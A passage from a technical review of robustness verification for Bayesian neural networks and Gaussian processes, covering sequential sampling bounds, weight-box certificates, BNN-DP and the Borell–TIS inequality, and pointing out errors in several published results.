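An inequality that Massart published in 1990 requires fewer when p is close to 0 or 1, because the verdicts then vary less. The difficulty is that it depends on p, which is unknown. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018), in *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, describe a way around this. The checker computes a confidence interval [a, b] for p, with an error probability α₁ smaller than α, and uses the value in the interval that is closest to one half. If b is below one half, the requirement is

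N > (2/(9h²)) × ln(2/(α − α₁)) × (3b + h)(3(1 − b) − h).

With α₁ = 0.05, as in the BNN experiments, the product of the first two factors is 173.1. For b = 0.1, the remaining factors are 0.375 and 2.625, so the full product rounds up to 171. Cardelli and colleagues report that the method needs at most 171 samples when b is at most 0.1, and at most 181 when a is at least 0.9.

These two figures should be equal, since swapping "fails" and "passes" only swaps p and 1 − p. They differ because of a sign error. The formula for a above one half ends in (3a + h), but *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2017) derives (3a − h) in its proof, which gives 171 here too. The error adds a few extra draws and does no other harm.

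The algorithm starts with a target of 292 networks. After each verdict it updates the estimate and the interval, recalculates the Massart requirement, and sets the target to that number or 292, whichever is smaller. It stops when it has drawn that many networks.

Suppose 4 of the first 100 networks fail. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for p is then [0.011, 0.099], which gives a target of 170 networks. If 6 of the first 152 have failed, the upper end of the interval has fallen to 0.084 and the target to 152, so the algorithm stops with an estimate of 0.039. With no failures, it stops after 94 networks. If the end of the interval nearer one half stays between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Massart bound gives no saving and the algorithm draws all 292 networks.

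The theorem requires h to be smaller than both p and 1 − p. At h = 0.075 this excludes failure probabilities below 7.5%, where the method saves the most. The guarantee extends easily to these probabilities. When p is below h, the estimate cannot be more than h below p, because it cannot be negative, and Massart's one-sided inequality still limits the chance that it is more than h above p.

These counts assume independent draws. Variational inference and dropout provide independent draws, but successive networks in a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain resemble each other. Cardelli and colleagues used five steps of size 0.01 per sample, which would typically move a weight by only about 0.05. The prior standard deviation in the fully connected layer was 1. If a checker used consecutive networks from this chain, 292 verdicts could contain much less information than 292 independent ones.

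Choosing networks at random from a long stored chain makes the samples independent, but the guarantee then applies to the stored list rather than the posterior. If the list has fewer than 292 networks, the checker might as well verify all of them and get the exact proportion.

### Three posteriors on digits and traffic signs

The experiments compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout on the same type of network. In one set of tests, Cardelli and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 512 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens. They picked two test images at random and estimated the Problem 1 probability for a range of region sizes ε and tolerances d.

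These tests used a real verifier, a method by Ruan and colleagues that bounds the network's output over T and finds the inputs where the output is lowest and highest. The method was too slow for whole images, so only one marked feature of each digit could vary. The guarantees therefore don't cover changes to the rest of the image.

As expected, estimated robustness fell when the region grew or the tolerance shrank. It changed gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, though it varied less with variational inference. With dropout it fell sharply from 1 to 0, so at most settings either nearly all the sampled networks passed the robustness check or nearly all failed it, and the BNN behaved almost like a single fixed network.

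The three BNNs had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty about the weights, as other researchers had found in work without adversarial inputs. The evidence is limited to two images and one feature, but it shows that the estimated probability can depend strongly on the approximate posterior.

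The other tests addressed Problem 2 and used gradient attacks in place of the verifier. On the full ten-class MNIST set, the team estimated robustness for 50 random test images at several attack strengths. The values for dropout, and to a lesser extent variational inference, again lay close to 0 or 1, while those for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo clustered around their average. Weak attacks consistently failed against dropout, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more robust than dropout to strong ones.

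The more robust BNN, trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was not the most accurate. Cardelli and colleagues report in their preprint that its accuracy on MNIST was roughly 87%, which is poor for this data set. They conclude that a user who cares only about ordinary inputs would choose dropout, while one making risky decisions might accept lower accuracy in exchange for robustness. The second user would give up a lot of accuracy, since the network misclassifies roughly 13% of ordinary digits.

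The traffic-sign experiment used two classes from GTSRB, a German collection, and a convolutional network with 25 filters followed by a layer of 256 units, about 4.3 million weights in total. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached about 92% accuracy with this network, and the paper describes applying the method to larger networks as challenging.

The traffic-sign networks were generally less robust than the digit networks. But for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and dropout, measured robustness stayed above zero even under strong attacks, largely because the class was drawn at random. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability to 0.3 and makes another class more probable, the draw is still correct 30% of the time, while a system that picked the most probable class would always be wrong. Positive robustness under a strong attack can therefore mean only that the networks made wrong predictions with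 low confidence. The variational BNN was overconfident, so its robustness fell quickly to zero.

### When an attack replaces the verifier

A successful attack proves that a network fails somewhere in T. A failed attack proves nothing, as with Gowal and colleagues' digit classifier.

When an attack replaces the verifier, sampling estimates the attack's success rate. If half the networks drawn from the posterior have an adversarial example in T, and the attack finds one for 70% of those, it succeeds on 35% of all draws. Measured robustness then approaches 0.65 as the number of draws grows, although the true P_safe is 0.5. The sampling guarantee still holds, but it applies to the attack's success rate rather than to P_safe.

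When the property is an ordinary fixed one, such as the right class having the highest score, the attack's success rate is a lower bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling error. The reported robustness is therefore an upper bound on P_safe. In the digit and traffic-sign tests, Cardelli and colleagues attacked each sampled network separately, which makes the bound tighter than reusing one distorted image would. They present the tests as measuring vulnerability to known attacks, and the figures are informative for that purpose, but they are not evidence that adversarial examples are absent.

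The choice of attack also changes the measured values. When Cardelli and colleagues repeated the tests with a weaker, one-step attack, the general trade-off between accuracy and robustness stayed the same, but the values shifted slightly, which they attribute to the attack's weakness. An attack might also work better on networks from one posterior than on those from another, which would look like a difference in robustness.

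Attacks are popular because they are fast. The statistical check of one image took 120 seconds on average and covered 94 to 292 networks, which is between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds per network. If a verifier needed five minutes per network, the limit that Le and Cao set in their seed experiments, it would take just over 24 hours to check 292 networks for a single image.

Verifiers have improved since 2019, and the one Le and Cao used could handle whole MNIST images, not just one feature. A newer verifier can replace the old one without changing the sampling, but it may run out of time on some networks.

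A checker can combine an attack with a verifier. It attacks each drawn network first and runs the verifier only if the attack fails, since a successful attack already shows that the network is not robust. Suppose that out of 150 networks, the attack breaks 30, the verifier proves 105 robust, and 15 remain undecided. The share of robust networks in the sample is then between 70% and 80%. Clopper–Pearson limits give a range of 0.63 to 0.86 for P_safe, with a total error probability of 0.075. This range is wider because of the undecided networks, but it is still valid.

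### Does the proof cover repeated checks?

The sampling rule can exceed its stated error rate because it recalculates the interval after every verdict and stops the first time the sample is large enough. The same can happen when a tool recomputes an interval until it is narrow enough.

Jegourel and colleagues proved their bound in 2017 for a sample size n fixed in advance. The proof bounds the probabilities of two errors and adds them. The interval fails to contain p with probability at most α₁. If it does contain p, a sample large enough for the worst value in the interval is also large enough for p, so the estimate is off by more than h with probability at most α − α₁. The probability of either error is therefore at most α.

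Their algorithm may perform this check hundreds of times, and each new interval could miss p. Jegourel and colleagues justify the repeated check in 2018 by arguing that the bound holds "for any couple (m, n)", meaning any number of successes m in any number of samples n. This argument applies to each check separately and does not bound the probability of an error when the algorithm stops, so the proof does not cover repeated checks. In their 2017 paper, Jegourel and colleagues criticise a simpler method for the same reason, because no theorem guarantees the coverage of the first interval that is narrow enough.

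Budde and colleagues nevertheless class the Jegourel scheme as sound, describing it as a two-step method that is "not truly sequential". A scheme that computes one interval and derives one sample size from it is sound, but the algorithms published in 2017 and 2018 recheck after every sample, as does the BNN version.

The missing proof probably made little difference to the BNN results. If p = 0.5, the algorithm almost always draws all 292 networks. By the normal approximation, the estimate is off by more than 0.075 only about 1% of the time, well below the permitted failure rate of 7.5%. If p is near 0 or 1, the algorithm is even less likely to stop early with an error that large.

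Simulations by Jegourel and colleagues support the same conclusion. They repeated the procedure 200 times for each of seven values of p, with h = 0.01 and a target of 95%. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, the estimate was close enough in at least 99% of repetitions at every value. With the textbook normal interval, it was close enough in only 92.5% of repetitions at p = 0.01, because the interval was too narrow and stopped the sampling early. They recommend another approximate interval, Agresti–Coull, to save samples, but with an approximate interval the guarantee would no longer be proven, even for a fixed n.

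The rule can be repaired by dividing the error probability among the checks. In *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, Parmentier and Legay allow check number t an error probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), where δ is the total allowed. The shares δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on add up to at most δ, however long sampling continues. Their theorem concerns relative error, but the same division would work for the intervals in the BNN algorithm.

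The rest of the argument still holds under repeated checks, because the reasoning behind Massart's inequality also bounds the probability that the estimate is off by more than h at a given sample size or any larger one. However, the maximum sample size would have to rise from 292 to 390, because only α − α₁ = 0.025 of the error probability remains for the estimate. The wider intervals also delay stopping, so with no failures the repaired rule stops after 154 networks instead of 94.

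At these settings, fixing the number of networks in advance is simpler and requires less computation. With h = 0.075 and α = 0.075, a Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 150 networks in the worst case, roughly half of 292, if the checker reports the midpoint of the interval as its estimate. The proof is complete because the number of networks does not depend on the verdicts. Even the unrepaired sequential rule needs fewer draws only when about 96% or more of the networks give the same verdict.

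## Can a Bayesian network's robustness be bounded without sampling error?

The sampling method always leaves a small probability that its estimate of P_safe is off by more than the stated margin. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by examining whole ranges of weights instead of single draws, which gives a lower bound on P_safe that holds with certainty. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound on P_safe and bounds on the averaged decision.

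### Safe and unsafe boxes

P_safe is the posterior probability of the set of weights that make the network locally robust on T. Nobody can describe that set exactly for a real network, but a checker can find parts of it.

The method looks for box-shaped parts of the weight space, in which each weight has its own range. The checker draws a set of weights from the posterior, builds a box that extends a chosen number of standard deviations either side of each weight, and tries to prove that every network in the box is locally robust. If the proof succeeds, the box is safe and its posterior probability counts towards the lower bound. If not, the checker discards the box and draws again.

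For a posterior in which the weights are independent and normal, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight:

P(box) = Π_j [Φ((u_j − μ_j)/s_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/s_j)],

where weight j has mean μ_j, standard deviation s_j and the range [l_j, u_j] in the box. The random draws only determine where the boxes go, so an unlucky draw can make the bound low but not false.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w·x. The posterior for w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, x can be anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], and outputs above 0.5 are acceptable. When w is positive, the lowest output is 0.9w, so w is safe if it is above 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. P_safe is the posterior probability that w is above this threshold, which is 0.987.

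Without using this fact, a checker might start with the box [0.6, 1.4], which extends two standard deviations either side of the mean. The lowest output for w in this box and x in its range is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the box is safe and P_safe is at least 0.954. The box [1.4, 2.0] is also safe, and adding it raises the bound to 0.977. The bound is still about 0.01 below P_safe, almost entirely because it leaves out weights between 0.556 and 0.6.

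Unsafe boxes give the upper bound. A network fails if it gives an unacceptable output at any point of T, so the checker picks one input and tries to prove that every network in the box fails there. At x = 0.9, every w in [0, 0.55] gives an output of at most 0.495. This box has probability 0.012, so P_safe is at most 0.988.

The proof depends on the choice of input. It would not work at x = 1.1, where a weight of 0.55 gives 0.605, which is acceptable. For real networks, Wicker and colleagues attack the drawn network to find a promising input, then use bound propagation to prove that the whole box fails at that input.

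Boxes around random draws can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some weights more than once. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so its probability is easy to compute. Subtracting the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps from the total gives a valid lower bound, because this removes at least as much probability as was overcounted.

### Proving that a box is safe

Ordinary bound propagation multiplies a range of incoming values by a known weight. With a box of weights, each weight also has a range, and the smallest and largest products occur at the endpoints of the two ranges. If a weight is in [−0.2, 0.6] and the incoming value is in [0.5, 1], the four endpoint products are −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the product is in [−0.2, 0.6]. The checker adds up these ranges for each unit, applies the activation function to both ends of the sum and moves on to the next layer.

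The tighter method of propagating linear functions needs an extra step, because the product of a weight w and an incoming value z is not linear. Let l be the lowest possible weight and m the lowest possible incoming value. Neither w − l nor z − m can be negative, so (w − l)(z − m) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives

wz ≥ lz + mw − lm,

and the right-hand side is linear in w and z. A similar inequality gives an upper bound. On a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units, interval propagation took between 26 and 136 seconds per property, and linear propagation took about five times as long for slightly tighter bounds.

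Both kinds of propagation overestimate the range of outputs, so the proof can fail even when a box is safe. The lower and upper bounds on P_safe may therefore not meet, however many boxes the checker tries.

### How much of the posterior a box can hold

The method becomes much harder to use when there are many weights. For one weight, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean holds 95.4% of the probability. For 100 independent weights, a box with the same range for each weight holds 0.954^100, or less than 1%. The table shows the largest share of the probability that one box can hold, which occurs when the box is centred on the mean. The last column is for a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 10 outputs.

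| Half-width of the box | 100 weights | 1,000 weights | 101,770 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.95% | 6 × 10^(−19)% | practically 0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 76% | 6.7% | practically 0 |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.4% | 93.9% | 0.16% |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.99% | 99.94% | 94.3% |

Using more boxes does not solve the problem. Wicker and colleagues say that the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of hidden units. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) say that it must grow exponentially, and the table supports their claim. With 1,000 weights and boxes of two standard deviations, covering half the posterior would take more than 10^19 boxes.

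Wider boxes hold more probability but are harder to prove safe. Suppose a unit sums 100 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an input of 1. The standard deviation of the sum is √100 × 0.1 = 1. A box of four standard deviations lets every weight move by 0.4 in the same direction, which changes the sum by 40, or 40 of its own standard deviations. A network this extreme would almost never be drawn from the posterior, but the proof has to cover it because it lies in a corner of the box.

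The method can still work for large networks if the posterior is very narrow. Batten and colleagues found that the weights of six networks that classify digits, taken from the 2020 paper, had standard deviations of around 0.00001. Within a box of five standard deviations, each weight changes by at most 0.00005. Even if all 784 pixels were at full brightness, these changes would shift a first-layer sum by at most 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the shift could be 3.9.

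But a BNN with such a narrow posterior is close to a single fixed network. For one of these classifiers, Batten and colleagues obtained a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% on 89.1% of the correctly classified images. The user then learns little more from a guaranteed bound on P_safe than from an ordinary proof for the network with average weights.

### Errors in the published bounds

Batten and colleagues also found a mistake in the program behind the 2020 results. The program combined the boxes' ranges separately for each weight, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. It should have multiplied the probabilities within each box, then added the results.

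For example, suppose a network has two weights. One safe box contains the lower half of both weights' distributions, and another contains the upper half of both. Each box has probability 1/4, so their total probability is 1/2. The program would have found that together the boxes cover the whole range of each weight, and returned 1 × 1 = 1.

The published bounds were therefore too high. The 2020 paper reported that, for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. With the corrected program, Batten and colleagues obtained an average bound of 22% for this network. They did not recompute the paper's bounds of 0.97 and above for the collision-avoidance network, so those figures are unreliable too.

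Some of the 2023 results are also hard to reconcile with the method. Wicker and colleagues analysed 40 BNNs that advise aircraft on how to turn, and divided the possible inputs into 1.8 million regions. They reported that P_safe was above 0.98 in 74% of the regions and below 0.05 in 21%. For each bound they used five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has about 1,250 weights, so by the paper's formula, five such boxes hold less than a millionth of a normal posterior. The lower bound could then never exceed 0.000001, nor the upper bound fall below 0.999999. Either the settings differed from those reported or the program did not follow the formula.

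This objection does not apply to the finite lists of networks that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces. For these, Wicker and colleagues shrink each box to a single network on the list and assign it that network's probability, so the bounds are certain for that list.

### Growing the boxes

In the original method, every box extends the same number of standard deviations, and the user must find a good size by trial and error. A size that is right for one image can be too large to prove safe for another, or smaller than necessary. Batten and colleagues let the size depend on the image. Their first algorithm, pure iterative expansion (PIE), starts with a small box around the drawn weights. If PIE can prove the box safe, it tries one twice as wide, then three times as wide, and so on. It keeps the last box it proved safe.

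The second algorithm, gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE), lets a box grow more in some directions than in others. In the one-weight example, a box cannot extend below 0.556, so a box symmetric about 1 must stop at 1.444 and holds at most 0.974 of the probability. Larger weights only make the output safer, so an asymmetric box can extend from 0.556 to 2.0. It holds 0.987, practically all of P_safe.

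GIE uses the gradient of the network's margin to find such directions. The box extends further upwards for weights whose increase raises the margin, and further downwards for weights whose increase lowers it. For weights that have no effect on the margin, such as those leading into a ReLU unit that is off, the box extends further in both directions. The gradient describes only small changes, so bound propagation still has to prove that each box is safe.

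Batten and colleagues compared the methods on 50 images of digits per network, allowing each method the same number of bound propagations per image. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe. "2 × 50" means two hidden layers of 50 units. The last row covers CIFAR-10 colour photographs, classified by a network in which only the last three layers have uncertain weights.

| Network | Data | ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
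|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | MNIST | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | MNIST | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | MNIST | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150 | MNIST | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| 2 × 512 | MNIST | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | MNIST | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time but greatly changed the bound for some images. On one photograph, the bound was 36.5% without the gradients and 97.8% with them.

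The radii are small, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. For the photographs ε is 0, so the image does not change and the bound covers only the uncertainty about the weights. Batten and colleagues also estimated P_safe by sampling 50 networks and checking each with interval propagation. For most of the Bayesian networks, the guaranteed bounds were below these estimates.

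The paper proves that PIE's bound is never lower than the fixed-size bound if both start from the same draws and the same box size. It claims the same for GIE, but the proof doesn't apply there because GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one, so it can fail where the fixed one passes. Starting with very small boxes makes this unlikely to matter in practice.

### Bounding the averaged decision

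P_safe does not determine whether the averaged decision is robust, so decision robustness needs bounds of its own. Wicker and colleagues again use boxes of weights, but they no longer need to sort them into safe and unsafe. For each box J_i, bound propagation gives the lowest probability that any network in the box assigns to class c anywhere in T. The lower bound on the average is

Σ_i P(J_i) × (lowest probability of class c in J_i) + (probability outside all the boxes) × 0.

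The upper bound uses the highest probability in each box and counts everything outside the boxes as 1.

Suppose one box holds 60% of the posterior and its networks give the true class a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. Another box holds 30%, and its networks give the true class a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60, and the upper bound is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.88. With two classes, a lower bound of 0.60 proves that the decision is robust. With more classes, the lower bound for the true class has to exceed either one half or the upper bound of every other class.

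The upper bound can also show that a BNN's confidence is suitably low. If no class can reach a chosen level of confidence anywhere in T, an attacker cannot get a confident prediction from a meaningless image by changing it slightly.

A regression network's output usually has no minimum or maximum, so the networks outside the boxes could change the average by any amount. A normal posterior always leaves some probability outside the boxes, so the formula gives an infinite bound unless something else limits the output.

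The formula also doesn't account for where in T each box has its worst case. Each of the earlier networks A, B and C gives the true class a probability of 0.1 at a different point of T. The formula averages these three minimums and returns 0.1, although the networks' average probability never falls below 0.63 in T. The method therefore cannot certify a BNN that is robust because its members make different mistakes.

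Wicker and colleagues reported that averaged decisions on typical MNIST digits were robust up to ε = 0.075, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 25 seconds of computation per image. On colour images of two kinds of traffic sign, they reported certifying 53.8% of 250 images at ε = 2/255 with a network of 471,000 weights, taking 34 seconds per image. These experiments used normal posteriors and three or five boxes with margins of 2.5 or 3 standard deviations. Such boxes hold less than 10^(−550) of the posterior, so the formula gives a lower bound of practically 0 and an upper bound of practically 1. The reported figures therefore need independent confirmation. The 2024 version reports useful bounds for networks with more than 16,000 inputs, which also need confirmation if they rely on similar boxes.

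### Clipping the posterior

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada and colleagues, 2021) instead treats verification as an optimisation problem with one constraint per layer and replaces the constraints with penalties. These penalties are numbers for a fixed network, but a BNN's layer values are random, so the penalties become functions of those values. The best choice of functions would give an exact answer, and simpler choices give valid but looser bounds.

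This method works only if every weight has a limited range. A normal distribution has no limits, so the user has to clip it, for example at three standard deviations. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object in *BNN-DP* that the clipped region contains very little of the original posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, it contains 0.1%.

The clipped region contains very little of the posterior probability because almost every network drawn from the full posterior has at least one weight beyond three standard deviations. But clipping changes the distribution of each individual weight only slightly, so the clipped BNN may well make nearly the same predictions as the original. The bound is certain for the clipped BNN, so users who deploy that BNN have a valid guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original because nobody has proved how much the predictions differ.

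### Working backwards through the layers

In BNN-DP, Adams and colleagues treat the layers of a BNN as the steps of a random process. They use dynamic programming to solve the problem one step at a time, working backwards from the last one, the output. The method needs neither clipping nor boxes of weights.

Let V_k(z) be the average final output when the values entering layer k are z. For the last layer, it is an average over that layer's weights alone. For the layer before, with random weights W,

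V_(k−1)(z) = E[V_k(relu(Wz))].

Continuing back to the input gives V_0(x), the averaged output at x, which determines the decision. The equation assumes that weights in different layers are independent, as most variational methods do.

Each step involves only one layer's weights, and this makes the averages manageable. For given values z, the sum that enters each unit is normal, because it is a sum of normal weights multiplied by fixed numbers. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, the average output of the relu unit is

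m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. For m = 0 and s = 1, this is 0.40. The function curves upwards everywhere, so a tangent gives a linear lower bound and a plane through suitable points above it gives a linear upper bound. The program uses these to turn linear bounds on V_k into linear bounds on V_(k−1).

A single linear function cannot stay close to V_k over an unlimited range. The program therefore splits the possible values at each layer into a central region, which holds nearly all the probability, and an outer region, which holds the rest. The outer region contributes little because normal tails shrink much faster than a linear function grows, and the bounds still cover the whole posterior.

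A small example shows why averaging one layer at a time helps. Suppose the input x is in [0.9, 1.1], the hidden unit computes relu(w1·x), and the output is w2 times the result. Both weights are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The average of w2 is 1, so V_1(z) = z. The average of relu(w1·x) is almost exactly x, so the averaged output lies in [0.9, 1.1]. A method that allows the worst combination of weights within three standard deviations must consider every weight from 0.4 to 1.6, so its output range is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.14 to 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 2.82.

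BNN-DP also tracks x, since V_0 is a function of the input. It can therefore use some of the information about where in T the output is low, which the box formula discards.

### How tight and how fast

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with Berrada and colleagues' method on 100 test inputs per network. The table shows results with weights clipped at three standard deviations, which favours the older method because the clipping ignores most of the posterior. For Kin8nm, a data set of robot-arm readings, the measure is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output, so smaller is better. For images, it is the largest ε at which the method proved the decision robust, so larger is better. The times are averages over all the networks tested on that kind of data.

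| Network | Data | Measure | BNN-DP | Clipped weights | Time, BNN-DP | Time, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | Kin8nm, ε = 0.01 | Gap | 0.044 | 0.3 | 13 s | 8 s |
| 2 × 256 | Kin8nm, ε = 0.001 | Gap | 0.97 | 2,716 | 13 s | 8 s |
| 3 × 256 | Kin8nm, ε = 0.0005 | Gap | 69 | 22 million | 13 s | 8 s |
| 1 convolutional layer + 1 × 64 | Fashion MNIST | Largest ε | 0.00065 | 0.00122 | 4 s | 319 s |
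| 2 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | Largest ε | 0.00007 | 0.00010 | 2 s | 201 s |

On fully connected MNIST classifiers, BNN-DP certified larger radii than the older method. With one hidden layer of 64 units, it certified a radius of 0.0150, compared with 0.0102 for the older method. With three hidden layers, the radii were 0.0032 and 0.0016.

On the convolutional networks, the clipped method certified larger radii than BNN-DP but took around 100 times as long. Adams and colleagues attribute the larger radii to clipping, which keeps a smaller share of the posterior as networks grow, whereas BNN-DP's radius holds for the whole posterior.

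BNN-DP's bounds are much tighter than the older method's on deeper networks, but they are still too loose to be useful there. On a noisy sine wave with two inputs, it left a gap of 14 between the upper and lower bounds for a network with three layers of 256 units, although a sine wave only varies between −1 and 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius for CIFAR-10 is about a fiftieth of one brightness step, and the deterministic verifiers in the 2026 competition worked with radii a hundred times larger.

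BNN-DP's running time grows polynomially with the number of layers and units. Splitting the central region into smaller pieces would tighten the bounds, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. In almost all the experiments, BNN-DP used only two regions per hidden layer. It gives no bound on P_safe, because it averages the networks' outputs and does not track which networks fail.

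### Bounding the bad tail

An average can also hide how badly the worst networks fail. Suppose that, at the worst point of T, the margin between the right class and the others is 2 for 95% of the posterior and −0.1 for the remaining 5%. Then P_safe is 0.95 and the average margin is 1.9. If the margin for that 5% were −10 instead, P_safe would still be 0.95 and the average would still be positive, at 1.4.

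Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes, distinguishes the two cases. For the worst 5%, it is −0.1 in the first and −10 in the second. Zhang and colleagues introduced this measure to BNN certification in 2024, calling the approach risk-averse certification. Their guarantees are statistical because they depend on sampled networks.

Boxes of weights could in principle give a guaranteed bound on the tail, but any posterior probability outside the boxes would have to be treated as the worst possible outcome. To bound the worst 5%, the boxes would need to contain well over 95% of the posterior, which is rarely possible when the network has many weights.

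### Certainty compared with sampling

Sampling can bound P_safe with an extremely small error probability. If a verifier proves all 270 independently drawn networks robust, P_safe is above 0.95 except with probability one in a million. With 405 networks, the error probability is one in a billion. For P_safe, this weakens Wicker and colleagues' argument that statistical bounds may not be enough for safety-critical uses. The mistake in the 2020 program was a likelier source of error than sampling with either number of networks.

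Sampling, as in the method of Cardelli and colleagues, also scales better, because the number of networks to draw does not depend on the number of weights or the width of the posterior. Propagating bounds through a box of weights gives looser results, and the box becomes less useful with each added weight. Computing a bound without sampling error can be faster than verifying hundreds of sampled networks, but only if the posterior is so narrow that one box around the mean holds most of it.

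The case for bounds without sampling error is stronger for the averaged decision. Sampling networks gives a good estimate of their average output at one input, but decision robustness concerns every input in T. BNN-DP computes bounds that cover all of these inputs at once.

If the designer can choose how the BNN makes its predictions, a simpler option is to draw a fixed set of networks once, say 20, and average their outputs for every prediction. A working system has to average a finite number of networks anyway, because the exact average over a normal posterior cannot be computed. If it draws new networks for every prediction, its outputs vary slightly from one time to the next, and a certificate for the exact average does not quite cover them. The average of 20 fixed networks is a single large network with fixed weights, so a deterministic verifier can check the decision the system actually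 makes, without clipping or boxes of weights. The proof is certain for the average of those 20 networks, but it does not bound P_safe for the posterior they came from.

Related papers address different problems. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) also replaces a random network with fixed ones to use ordinary bound propagation, but it does so to train variational autoencoders, which turn an input into a random code and then reconstruct the input from that code. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) bounds the average error on new data under attack instead of the behaviour around one input. It covers only linear models, and its bounds are conservative even for these simple models.

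## What can be guaranteed for Gaussian processes?

Guaranteed bounds for a BNN loosen as the number of weights grows, and they apply to an approximate posterior. Gaussian process regression avoids both problems because it has no weights and its posterior is exact.

### The exact posterior

Let X be the N training inputs and y the observed values, each with independent normal noise of variance s². The prior has mean m(x) and covariance k(x, x′), a function called the kernel. Write G = k(X, X) + s²I for the N × N matrix of prior covariances between training inputs, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. The posterior is another GP, with

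mean μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) G^(−1) (y − m(X)),

covariance c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) G^(−1) k(X, x′).

In the earlier example of two function values with correlation 0.8, adding noise of variance 0.25 to the observation lowers the second value's mean from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises its variance from 0.36 to 0.49.

A guarantee based on these formulas applies to the exact posterior, so there is no approximation error to account for. But the posterior depends on the kernel and the noise level. Practitioners usually fit the kernel's settings, such as the distance over which function values stay correlated, to the training data and then treat them as known. The observed values y do not appear in the covariance formula, so once the settings are fixed, a surprising observation does not increase the GP's uncertainty. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a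 survey of controllers that plan ahead with a learned model, points to confidence bounds for GPs that hold even when the model has some error.

### From one input to a whole region

Plots of a GP usually include a band, such as μ(x) ± 1.96 standard deviations, that contains the function's value at any one input with probability 95%. The probability that the function stays inside the band throughout T can be much lower. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten inputs, at each of which a random function is safe with probability 0.85. The function is safe at all ten with probability 0.85^10 ≈ 0.197 if its values there are independent, but with probability 0.85 if they always rise and fall together. Summing the failure probabilities of single inputs does not give a useful bound either, because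 T usually contains infinitely many inputs.

Their main property concerns a fall in the output. For a test input x* in T and a tolerance δ, they bound

Prob[f(x*) − f(x) > δ for some x ∈ T], with f drawn from the posterior.

If f is the score of the correct class, only a decrease in f is harmful. The probability of such a decrease is the GP version of a failure probability, 1 − P_safe, with the acceptable outputs defined relative to f(x*).

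The difference f(x*) − f(x) is also a GP, since differences of jointly normal values are normal. Robustness depends on its supremum, its highest value on T. The exact distribution of the supremum is known for very few GPs, so Cardelli and colleagues bound it. They separate the difference into its mean, which is at most some number b on T, and a random part h(x) with mean zero. If the difference exceeds δ somewhere, h must exceed u = δ − b somewhere.

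The Borell–TIS inequality limits how often that happens. Let E be the expected supremum of h on T, and v the largest variance of h(x) at any x in T. Then, for u > E,

Prob[sup h > u] ≤ exp(−(u − E)²/(2v)).

The supremum therefore rises far above its average about as rarely as a single normal variable with variance v does. Suppose E = 0.1, v = 0.01 and u = 0.5. The exponent is −0.4²/0.02 = −8, so the probability is at most e^(−8), or about 0.0003. At one fixed input with the same variance, h exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.0000003. The bound over all of T is about a thousand times as large.

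This bound is one-sided and covers only falls. Including rises doubles it to 0.0007. For a model with several outputs, Cardelli and colleagues divide the tolerance equally among them and add up the two-sided bounds. This approach quickly becomes restrictive when there are many classes.

### Bounding the expected supremum

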